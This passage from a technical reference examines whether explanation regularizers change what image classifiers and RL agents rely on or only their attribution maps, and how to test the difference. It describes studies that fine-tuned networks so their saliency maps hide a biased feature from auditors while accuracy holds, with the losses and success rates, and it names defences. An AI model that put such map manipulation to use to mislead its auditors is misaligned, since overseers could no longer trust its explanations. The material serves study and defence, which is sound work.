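In the map for either action, the timer's gradient is ten times the ball's, yet the agent moves left whenever $u$ is positive, regardless of the timer. A consistency loss on the Q-value would push the agent to keep the timer visible, because hiding it changes the predicted return.

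A map can also miss a feature that determines the action. Suppose that braking at a traffic light always returns 5, while driving on returns 8 at green and 2 at red. At red the agent brakes, and the map of the braking value is flat over the light, even though the action depends on the light. SGQN computes its map and its consistency loss from the Q-value of one action at a time, so both errors could affect it. The difference between the Q-values of two actions avoids both errors in these examples, because it depends on the ball but not the timer in the first and on the traffic light in the second.

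## Experiments that change the map on purpose

The examples above show that a network can, in principle, keep using a feature that its map no longer shows. Several groups have trained real networks into this state. They trained a finished network a little further (fine-tuning) so that its attribution maps changed while its accuracy stayed almost the same. They wanted to warn people who use maps to audit networks, but the loss functions they used look much like explanation regularizers.

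Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income predictor relies on race and sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and changes the map that a regulator will inspect. Heo and colleagues did this to a small network trained on income data. Its map originally gave race and sex high importance. After fine-tuning, the map no longer showed either as important, and the network's accuracy was essentially unchanged.

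### The same form of loss

Their simplest manipulation minimizes

$$L = L_C + \frac{\lambda}{n\,d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h(x_i) - m\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss, $h(x_i)$ is the map for image $i$, $d$ is the number of values in the map and $m$ is a target map. The target was 1 in a frame around the edge of the image and 0 in the middle, so the network had to produce maps that highlight the frame, whatever the image contained.

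In the same notation, the attribution penalty of Ross and colleagues is

$$L = L_C + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|A_i\odot\big(h(x_i) - 0\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $A_i$ marks the irrelevant pixels. Apart from the small penalty on large weights that Ross and colleagues add, both losses consist of a classification loss and a squared distance between the map and a target. They differ in the type of map, the target and the pixels that count. Neither contains a term that measures reliance.

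Another version, called top-$k$, penalizes the absolute map values at the pixels that scored highest in the original network's map. Ross and colleagues did nearly the same when they marked the highest-gradient pixels as irrelevant and trained a new network, which learned a different rule. Heo, Joo and Moon's fine-tuned networks behaved differently from that network.

### Results on ImageNet

The researchers altered three standard classifiers trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The penalty used maps from either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation. The latter divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, according to their contributions. The researchers then checked 10,000 validation images with both methods and with gradients at a late layer.

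The table shows how often the map moved to the frame, in percent.

| Map in the penalty | Map checked | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Relevance propagation | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Relevance propagation | Grad-CAM | 0.8 | 42.1 | 35.7 |
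| Relevance propagation | Gradient | 66.8 | 81.1 | 88.2 |

These rates depend on a threshold that the researchers chose by comparing pictures with loss values. Still, the penalty usually altered the map it targeted, while its effect on other maps ranged from none to almost complete. A second attribution method, such as the occlusion maps that Bertoin and colleagues drew for SGQN, can therefore detect some display changes and miss others.

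Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points for the network's first guess (top-1) and about 1 point for its best five guesses (top-5). The largest drops were 3.1 and 1.6 points, both in ResNet50.

A harder manipulation swapped the maps of two classes, so that in a picture containing both, the map for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine and vice versa. With relevance propagation, the success rate on 200 test pictures varied by network, from about 95% in VGG19 to about a third in ResNet50 and zero in DenseNet121.

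Srinivas and Fleuret give an analytical reason why such changes are possible. The same function can be added to every raw score without affecting the decision.

### The pixel-removal test

A changed map could mean that the network now uses different pixels. To find out, Heo, Joo and Moon removed pixels step by step and measured how quickly the network's prediction deteriorated. They tested DenseNet121 before and after the top-$k$ manipulation with Grad-CAM, removing pixels in the order given by the original map, by the altered map, and at random.

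When pixels were removed in the order given by the original map, the performance of the two networks fell almost identically. The altered network evidently still depended on the pixels that its new map no longer highlighted. Removing pixels in the order given by the new map did less damage than removing them at random, so the new map was a worse guide than chance to which pixels the network depended on.

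This is a display change in a full-sized image classifier. However, the test covers only one of the many altered networks. It also averages over 10,000 images, so it could miss small shifts in reliance. The network had lost 1.3 points of top-1 accuracy, so some of its decisions had changed.

The altered maps were hard to expose by other means. Adding random noise to the weights affected the accuracy of original and altered networks similarly, and the altered maps mostly stayed altered. The manipulation also worked on a ResNet50 during adversarial training, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary or attacked images.

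SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over many copies of an image with random noise added, was much harder to alter. The researchers fine-tuned VGG19 with a penalty on the plain gradient and checked how the SmoothGrad maps changed. By the time these maps looked convincingly wrong, the network had lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy. The researchers did not penalize the SmoothGrad map itself in this test, and doing so might have altered it with less loss of accuracy.

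### Room away from the data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* why a map can be changed so freely. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and most directions in that space lead away from them. Training determines how the output changes from one realistic image to another, but not how it changes in those other directions.

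For any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, one can prove that a second classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all realistic data and has a gradient map close to the target. If realistic images vary in $d$ independent ways and have $D$ pixels, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the target is at most $d/D$, once both are scaled so that no value exceeds 0.5 in size. For $d = 100$ and $D = 10{,}000$, the error is at most 0.01.

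In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by $0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}}$, with gender coded as 1 or −1. Everyone pays 40% tax, so the bank can add

$$1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}),$$

which is zero for every applicant. The gradient is now 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so gender's 0.9 looks negligible. Yet changing an applicant's gender still moves the score by 1.8, exactly as before. An attribution penalty on gender would not have been deceived by this particular trick, because gender's own gradient is unchanged and only looks small beside the others.

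Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to produce maps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the maps closely resembled the target on test images too. A single altered network produced misleading maps under plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

The theorem doesn't say whether the altered network relies on different features, because reliance concerns inputs that may never occur in the data. Take a driving policy that sees a street feature $u$ and a dashboard light $v$, both between 0 and 1 and equal in every training image. A policy that outputs $v$ follows the light, and one that outputs $u$ follows the street. They agree on all the training data, but replacing the first with the second would be a real and desirable change. A third policy also agrees with them:

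$$f(u,v) = v + (u-v)\,e^{-100(u-v)^2}.$$

At every training image, the model's gradient is 1 for the street and 0 for the light, so its map is perfect. But with an empty road and the light on ($u=0$, $v=1$), its output is almost exactly 1, so it still follows the light.

Integrated gradients also miss this if the baseline is another training image, because $u$ and $v$ stay equal along the line between the two images. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image reveals it. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on both inputs, the average gradient is about 0.91 for the light and 0.09 for the street. This fits the difficulty Heo, Joo and Moon had with SmoothGrad.

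As a remedy, Anders and colleagues project each map onto the directions in which realistic data vary. They estimate these directions from an image's nearest neighbours or, for CIFAR-10, with a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The projected maps of original and altered networks looked alike, and manipulating the projected maps directly was considerably harder. Training the second network took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and the team expects the method to require a lot of computation for ImageNet.

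The projection also has a more basic limit for detecting shortcuts, because it gives all three driving policies above the same map, with a value of one half for the street and one half for the light. It prevents deception by discarding exactly the information that would distinguish the light from the street.

### Hiding a single feature

The closest match to an ordinary attribution penalty comes from Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*. They fine-tuned small networks on tables of personal data with the loss

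$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ij}}\right| ,$$

where $j$ is one sensitive feature, such as gender. This is nearly the penalty of Ross and colleagues, with absolute values instead of squares and the gradient of the loss instead of the summed log-probabilities.

After fine-tuning, the sensitive feature's importance fell under all six attribution methods tested, including for people not used in training. In the income data, gradient-times-input ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,485 people before fine-tuning and about three afterwards.

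For comparison, Dimanov and colleagues trained networks with the sensitive feature held constant. These were clearly less accurate than the altered networks, which did about as well as the originals. The researchers conclude that the altered networks had not simply stopped using the feature. They point out that gender takes only two values, so a network's output can be flat around each value and still differ between men and women. The accuracy comparison is indirect, but it shows that a display change can come from penalizing a feature somebody actually wants to suppress, as well as from a penalty with an arbitrary target.

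*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports a similar effect in text models. The models were trained to pay little attention to certain forbidden words but still relied on them.

### When a regularizer might do the same

These studies show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens by accident. Most of them started from a network that already relied on certain features, and Heo, Joo and Moon used very small learning rates, so the network could keep its old rule and adjust only the map. Regularizers usually act from the start of training, when the network has no rule to preserve. A new network's output also probably changes more smoothly with its input than a trained network's, which makes it harder for a sharp bend in the output to hide a feature from the map. However, HINT and SCR, the two methods for visual question answering, also fine-tune trained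 networks.

Whether the network itself changes along with its map also depends on which region the map is trained to highlight. A frame around the image is useless for classification, so a network that actually relied on it would lose accuracy. A good relevance mask highlights features that are useful for the task, so the network can learn to rely on them with much less loss of accuracy.

The advantage of hiding a shortcut over ignoring it depends on how much the shortcut improves the agent's predictions. Suppose that ignoring the dashboard light would raise the driving agent's classification loss by 0.20, while changing its response to hide its use of the light would add 0.05 through the penalty on large weights. If the attribution penalty for using the light openly is 0.01, open use adds the least loss. If it is 0.10, hiding adds the least, and this remains true even at 10, provided that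 hiding removes the attribution penalty completely. If the street is just as informative as the light, however, ignoring the light adds no loss. This may explain why Ross and colleagues got a real change in their toy images, where either of two rules gave perfect answers.

A stronger penalty therefore does not guarantee a targeted change. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, even small penalty weights shifted the maps, and larger ones added little. The maps improved in no simple pattern as the shortcut became more reliable, so the results neither confirm nor refute the idea that more valuable shortcuts are more likely to be hidden.

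The most direct way to prevent hiding is to penalize the gradient in a whole neighbourhood instead of at one image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose the penalty

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels and $\xi$ is a change to them. If this maximum is small and the neighbourhood includes both "light on" and "light off", the output can't change much between the two. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so the researchers search for it or compute a guaranteed upper bound.

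The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the group of test images where each method did worst.

| Penalty on irrelevant gradients | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| At the training image | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 63.0 |
| Averaged over noisy copies | 85.3 | 70.8 | 61.9 | 64.6 |
| Worst case found by search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
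| Guaranteed bound | 94.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

Averaging the penalty made little difference, although SmoothGrad, which also uses averaging, had been hard to manipulate. Controlling the worst case helped more, especially when the bounds on it were guaranteed. Some results varied between runs, by as much as 25 points for the averaged penalty on the plant data.

Another test on Salient ImageNet compares how strongly networks respond to changes in relevant and irrelevant regions. A higher score means a relatively stronger response to the relevant regions. The score was 48.5 without a penalty, 51.6 with the penalty applied at single images, and 68.5 with the worst-case search. The single-image penalty therefore changed the network's behaviour only slightly.

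### Tests in ordinary training

Two 2026 studies looked for a gap between maps and behaviour in networks that were not deliberately trained to deceive. Dembinsky and colleagues found one, as described earlier, but they also found that faithfulness scores could fall when training included no loss term on the map. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, training on the clothing alone raised accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, yet all six attribution methods became less faithful. A fall in faithfulness therefore does not prove that a display change has occurred.

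In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. Their regularizer makes the Grad-CAM map of a cropped or flipped scan match the original scan's map, cropped or flipped the same way. It doesn't use tumour outlines.

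The highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of scans with the regularizer and 27.2% without it. Accuracy was 94.9% with the regularizer and 93.6% without it. Tests of whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the network gave mixed results. The regularized network had a better average score when pixels were restored in the map's order (0.78 against 0.73), but a worse one when they were deleted in that order (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). Removing whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks.

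The maps moved toward the tumours but did not clearly become better descriptions of the network. The maps may have changed without any change in what the network computes, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the researchers did not measure whether the network's reliance on the tumour itself had changed. They used one dataset and one random seed. Earlier work had also shown that the tumour type in these scans can be predicted from tissue outside the tumour.

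## Tests of what a trained policy responds to

It is easier to test directly what a model relies on when the model is a simulated agent than when it is a classifier of medical scans, because the simulator can render the same scene again with only one thing changed.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first surveyed how researchers use attribution maps of game-playing agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. Only three of these claims (7%) came with any further experiment, and one of those experiments consisted only of more maps from more games.

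They then tested three of their own claims, each of the form that certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent them in a certain way and therefore behaves in a certain way. They ran the tests in Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. For each altered game state, they made three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and hiding whole objects.

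In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore it.

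In Amidar, the player walks through a grid of passages and avoids enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. Every alteration affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency over the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and statistically significant for only one of the four alterations.

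The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

None of the three claims held up as stated, but they failed in different ways. In Amidar, the map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score changed how the agent played, but it didn't show which changes would do harm. In the other two cases, Atrey and colleagues measured whether the map followed the object, not whether the agent's actions did. An agent might aim at tunnels even if its map doesn't follow them, so these tests remove the evidence for the claims without showing that the claims are false. With only three hypotheses, chosen because they looked interesting or were popular, we also can't estimate how often such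 claims fail in general.

### Why redrawing is cleaner than blanking

If the researcher covers the ball with a grey patch, the network may react to the patch itself. If the researcher instead removes the ball from the game state, the game draws the new frame as usual, so everything in it stays consistent. For the driving agent, the researcher would switch on the lamp in the simulator, which would also draw any glow the lamp casts on the dashboard.

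Redrawing a scene can alter more than the feature under test, which Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention. For example, moving an enemy also changes which route is safe, so the right action may change too. A redrawn scene may also be unlike anything in training, which can't be avoided when the test has to break a correlation the agent learned. If the agent has memory, repeated edits can conflict with what it has already seen.

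An intervention can also miss a policy's reliance on a feature that appears twice. Suppose the lamp's reflection is visible in the windshield. Replacing only the lamp or only the reflection may leave the braking unchanged, even though replacing both would make the agent brake much less.

What a test measures also depends on whether it compares single actions or whole games. Comparing the policy's action probabilities on two versions of the same frame measures reliance as defined earlier. Letting the agent play the altered game shows whether that reliance affects how well it plays, but after its first different action the agent also sees different frames, so the total reward no longer isolates the effect of one feature.

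Tests should also change things the agent is supposed to respond to. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to reach a coin while dodging monsters and other hazards. *CoinRun videos* shows an agent that trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still dodges the monsters and runs to the end, where it gets no reward. A second agent, trained with the coin at varying places in the last fifth of the level, collects the coin wherever it is. Both agents could appear robust in a test that changed only the backgrounds.

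### Does the map depend on the network?

An attribution method can only reveal a change in a policy if its maps depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this:

- In the model randomization test, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after.
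- In the data randomization test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

The maps should change a great deal in both tests. Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. Someone judging by eye could have taken such a map for a sensible explanation.

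*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Guided backpropagation and related methods produce maps that resemble the input, and they give a pixel a high score when it activates many neurons, whether or not those neurons affect the decision.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original images made the test too hard to pass. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, which is correct for the trained network. They built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from an outline of everything in the image. In one task, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs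 in an untrained network but only the relevant one in the trained network. Their evidence is mostly example pictures. They also conclude that passing such a test doesn't show much either.

The two results are compatible, because guided backpropagation can highlight the right object in a crowded scene and still give nearly the same map for two networks that make different decisions about a simple scene.

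The same problem could affect saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), which take their training masks from guided backpropagation. Their training scenes show a robot in front of a fixed background, much like the single-object pictures in which guided backpropagation failed. The masks could therefore land on the robot because it has strong edges, not because the Q-value depends on it. Such masks might still work well as a rough outline of the robot, but they wouldn't explain the agent. However, the first maps in SGQN training reportedly look random, which they shouldn't if the weights made no difference. Repeating the model randomization test on a trained SGQN agent would help settle the question.

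### Shortcuts nobody has named

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation maps help people find a shortcut they don't already know about. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class it was planted in. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if they switched less than 10% of the time.

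The table shows how closely maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps would score 1.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, tag used | Hand X-rays, tag not used | Dog photos, tag used | Dog photos, tag not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
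| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation located the tag best when the network used it, but it also highlighted the tag most when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the tag slightly better in networks that ignored it than in networks that used it. So a bright spot on a saliency map is weak evidence that a network relies on that part of the image, at least for a conspicuous object like a tag. None of the methods detected the blurred background well.

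Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only have untagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave similar maps for networks that relied on the tag and for normal ones (similarity 0.75). The other methods gave less similar maps (0.35 to 0.39), but a viewer can't identify the shortcut just from a difference between two maps.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the defective classifier got a median rating of 3 from people who saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 from people who saw no explanation. A warning did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad. The only group that rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, was warned and also saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut.

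Inspecting the new map is therefore a poor way to tell whether an agent trained with an explanation regularizer has replaced one shortcut with another.

### Following the map through training

Attribution maps can still be useful if a behavioural test accompanies them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) adds up the attribution scores over each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and tracks each object's share during training. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation and repeats the key results with three other methods. The test images stay the same throughout, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights, which partly answers the edge-detector objection.

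The researchers compared four learning algorithms in Breakout, with ten agents each. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attribution in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents lost hardly any. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

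Here the maps correctly predicted which agents would fail, and the wall test shows that the failure was specific to the bricks. The algorithms differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied one likely cause, the size of the buffer in which DQN stores past experience for repeated training. With smaller buffers, the bricks' share of the attribution fell from about 60% to about 25%, and the agents coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and this experiment had only three agents per setting.

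A second case used a modified Pong with two balls. In one version, only the first ball affected the reward. In the other, the agent also earned a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Attribution concentrated on the first ball in the first version and on the second ball in the second version. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls, and the agents mostly chose the ball with more attribution. In the version where the second ball was worthless, it still received some attribution, and the agents still sometimes went after it.

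In the third case, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. The agent received camera images and proprioception, which is information about the arm's joints and muscles. Attribution fell mostly on proprioception. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorized where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. The buttons received a significantly larger share of the attribution in these agents.

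This evidence is weaker than the Breakout result. The agents with moving buttons never got good at the task, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons. The comparison is also between separately trained agents. A direct test of whether an agent relies on the buttons' position would have been to train it with fixed buttons and then move them.

All these agents were trained without an explanation regularizer. The link between their maps and their behaviour may not hold once training optimizes the map itself. The method could still help detect this. At each checkpoint, one could record the map's score over the brake light and the effect of switching the light on. If the score fell steadily while the effect stayed level, the regularizer would be changing the map but not the agent's response to the light.

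### Removing a feature from inside the network

Researchers can also intervene on the network instead of the scene. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this with a CoinRun agent that failed to complete about one in 200 levels. The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of the agent's five convolutional layers and grouped the results into a few directions, which are combinations of channels that tended to matter together. Some directions responded to recognizable things, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

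To blind the agent to an object, they edited the next layer's weights so that it no longer received anything along that object's direction $v$. The effect is the same as replacing the activations $h$ at each position with

$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v .$$

For example, if $h=(3,5)$ and $v=(1,0)$, then $h'$ is $(0,5)$. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by the object the agent hit.

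| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit raised buzzsaw failures more than thirtyfold without increasing other failures. The second also raised collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it.

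In the last row, the buzzsaws were invisible, so the agent could not see them at all. Removing the direction caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that repeated editing raised this to at most about 50% without harming other abilities, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A test on a regularized agent could mislead for the same reason. If removing the brake-light direction barely affects braking, the agent may have stopped using the light, or it may carry the same information along another direction.

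The method also depends on finding a direction that corresponds to the object. Hilton and colleagues could do this only in agents that had trained on many different levels. With 100 training levels, agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers rated an average of 20% of the features as interpretable. With 100,000 levels, the figures were about 99% and 84%. The ratings were subjective, and for one agent, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. Even so, the pattern suggests that the method is hardest to use on agents trained in narrow conditions, which are the most likely to have learned shortcuts.

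### Information that is present but unused

A common way to inspect a network is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's activations. If the probe can predict whether the brake light is on, that information is decodable, but the policy may not use it. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $h_1$ for the street and $h_2$ for the light, and the next layer computes the action from $h_1$ alone. A probe can decode the light perfectly from $h_2$, yet setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't change the action. A regularizer could therefore make a policy ignore the light while a probe can still predict its state, so a successful probe doesn't show that the regularizer failed.

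To show that an agent uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained probes to read an agent's plans from its internal state, then used the directions the probes had learned to write a worse plan into that state. The agent carried out the worse plan. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar result from 2023. A maze-solving agent behaved differently after its internal representation of a feature that only partly matched its goal was altered.

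The distinction also matters in large robot models. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to split activations into many features, then sets single features to zero while the robot works. In the vision-language part of one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, success stayed close to normal whichever feature the researchers removed. The model may not use those features, or other features may compensate when one is removed.

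*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found the opposite mismatch in another model, GR00T N1.7, where words for directions had a large estimated effect on the actions but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. The study also compared activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another and observes the result, with attribution patching, which estimates that result from gradients. The estimate was close in GR00T N1.7 but unreliable in the early layers of $\pi_{0.5}$, so gradients inside a network need checking, as gradients at the pixels do.

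### What each kind of change predicts

The table below is this reference's own synthesis. It compares a regularized agent with an otherwise identical agent trained without the regularizer. "The feature" means the one the regularizer was meant to suppress.

| Test | Targeted change | General change | Display change | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace irrelevant content | Actions depend less on the feature | Actions may depend less on it, and on unmarked features too | Actions depend on it as much as before | A second copy of the feature elsewhere in the scene |
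| Change relevant content | Actions still respond correctly | Response may be weaker or better | Response is the same | Edits that also change something else |
| Train with random masks | Most of the benefit disappears | The benefit remains | Behaviour is the same with either mask | Harm done by the random masks themselves |
| Use an attribution method not used in training | The feature fades there too | The feature may fade, along with others | The feature often remains visible | Blind spots that both methods share |
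| Remove the feature's internal representation | Smaller effect on actions | Effect may be smaller, for other features too | Same effect as before | Other internal routes for the same information |
| Measure performance without a shift | Similar, or lower if the feature was useful | May rise or fall | About the same | Nearly everything about which features the agent uses |

The first two tests work best together. Suppose that replacing the brake light originally shifts the action probabilities by 0.80 and changing the street shifts them by 0.60. If the shifts are 0.10 and 0.60 after regularization, the agent has become less sensitive to the light specifically. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, it has become half as sensitive to both and still responds more to the light than to the street. Both results would look like successes if only the light were tested. If the map changes but the shifts don't,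 regularization has changed the map without changing how the agent responds to the light or the street.

A random-mask control needs similar care, as the experiments on visual question answering showed. Other parts of training can also make the mask's contribution hard to see. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks. When they also penalized large weights, this share hardly affected the accuracy of several classifiers on the worst group. They suggest that the weight penalty may account for much of the robustness credited to mask-based methods.

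Checking the policy with a second attribution method is the easiest test but among the weakest, because in the deliberate manipulations described above, penalizing one kind of map sometimes altered others. The check is more convincing if the second method changes the input, as the pixel-removal test did.

### Tests on agents trained with a regularizer

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have run these tests on regularized agents. Researchers still usually rely on performance as evidence, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues do in their GABRIL experiments. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents without a regularizer, but their measure would also suit regularized ones. They mask parts of a robot's camera image, record how the predicted action changes, and compute the share of the total effect that comes from irrelevant regions. This share predicted how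 well policies generalized.

In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a related method that blends random pictures into a robot's training images, most strongly where the attribution map is low. As a control, they blend the pictures in equally everywhere, which needs no map. For simulated tasks and three types of policy, the table shows how far success in altered scenes fell below an ordinary agent's success in familiar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

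| Training | New backgrounds | New distracting objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (random cropping) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Equal blending everywhere | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Blending guided by the map | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Equal blending produced 0.36 of the 0.46 improvement, so more than three quarters of the benefit did not depend on the map. The map helped most with distracting objects, where knowing what to ignore should matter. A third version left the salient regions unchanged and replaced everything else. In a smaller comparison with one type of policy, it handled distracting objects as well as the full method (both lost 0.06) but did far worse with new backgrounds (a loss of 0.55, against 0.13 for the full method). A robustness test with only one kind of irrelevant content might not have shown this difference.

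The study closest to a full test is Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*. They start with a trained robot policy and blur or mask a region $S$ of its camera image $I$. The region's relevance is the resulting increase in the policy's action-prediction loss,

$$r(S) = L_{\text{act}}(I \text{ with } S \text{ suppressed}) - L_{\text{act}}(I).$$

A small network learns to predict the relevant regions, and an added loss then trains the policy to direct its attention toward them. The targets come from interventions rather than gradients or human gaze.

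Average success rose from 77.0% to 91.5% on four tasks that require fitting parts together to within about a millimetre, with 50 attempts per task. The share of attention on regions that people had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%. As a control, the researchers trained the small network without the interventions, which made the targets nearly uniform. Success on two of the tasks was then 37.5%, compared with 92.5% with the real targets. Zhu and colleagues note that uniform targets may damage what the policy had already learned, so this control probably exaggerates the benefit of the real targets.

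They also changed the scene in one task, joining two LEGO bricks, with 20 attempts per condition:

| Policy | Normal scene | Extra bricks nearby | Strong lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| ActGaze | 19 | 15 | 11 |

Extra bricks reduced the original policy's successes by five and ActGaze's by four, while strong lighting reduced them by seven and eight. Attention had moved a great deal toward the relevant regions, but these results show little sign that the policy had become less sensitive to irrelevant ones. There were so few attempts that a moderate effect could have been missed. The higher success in normal scenes is consistent with the policy aligning the parts more accurately.

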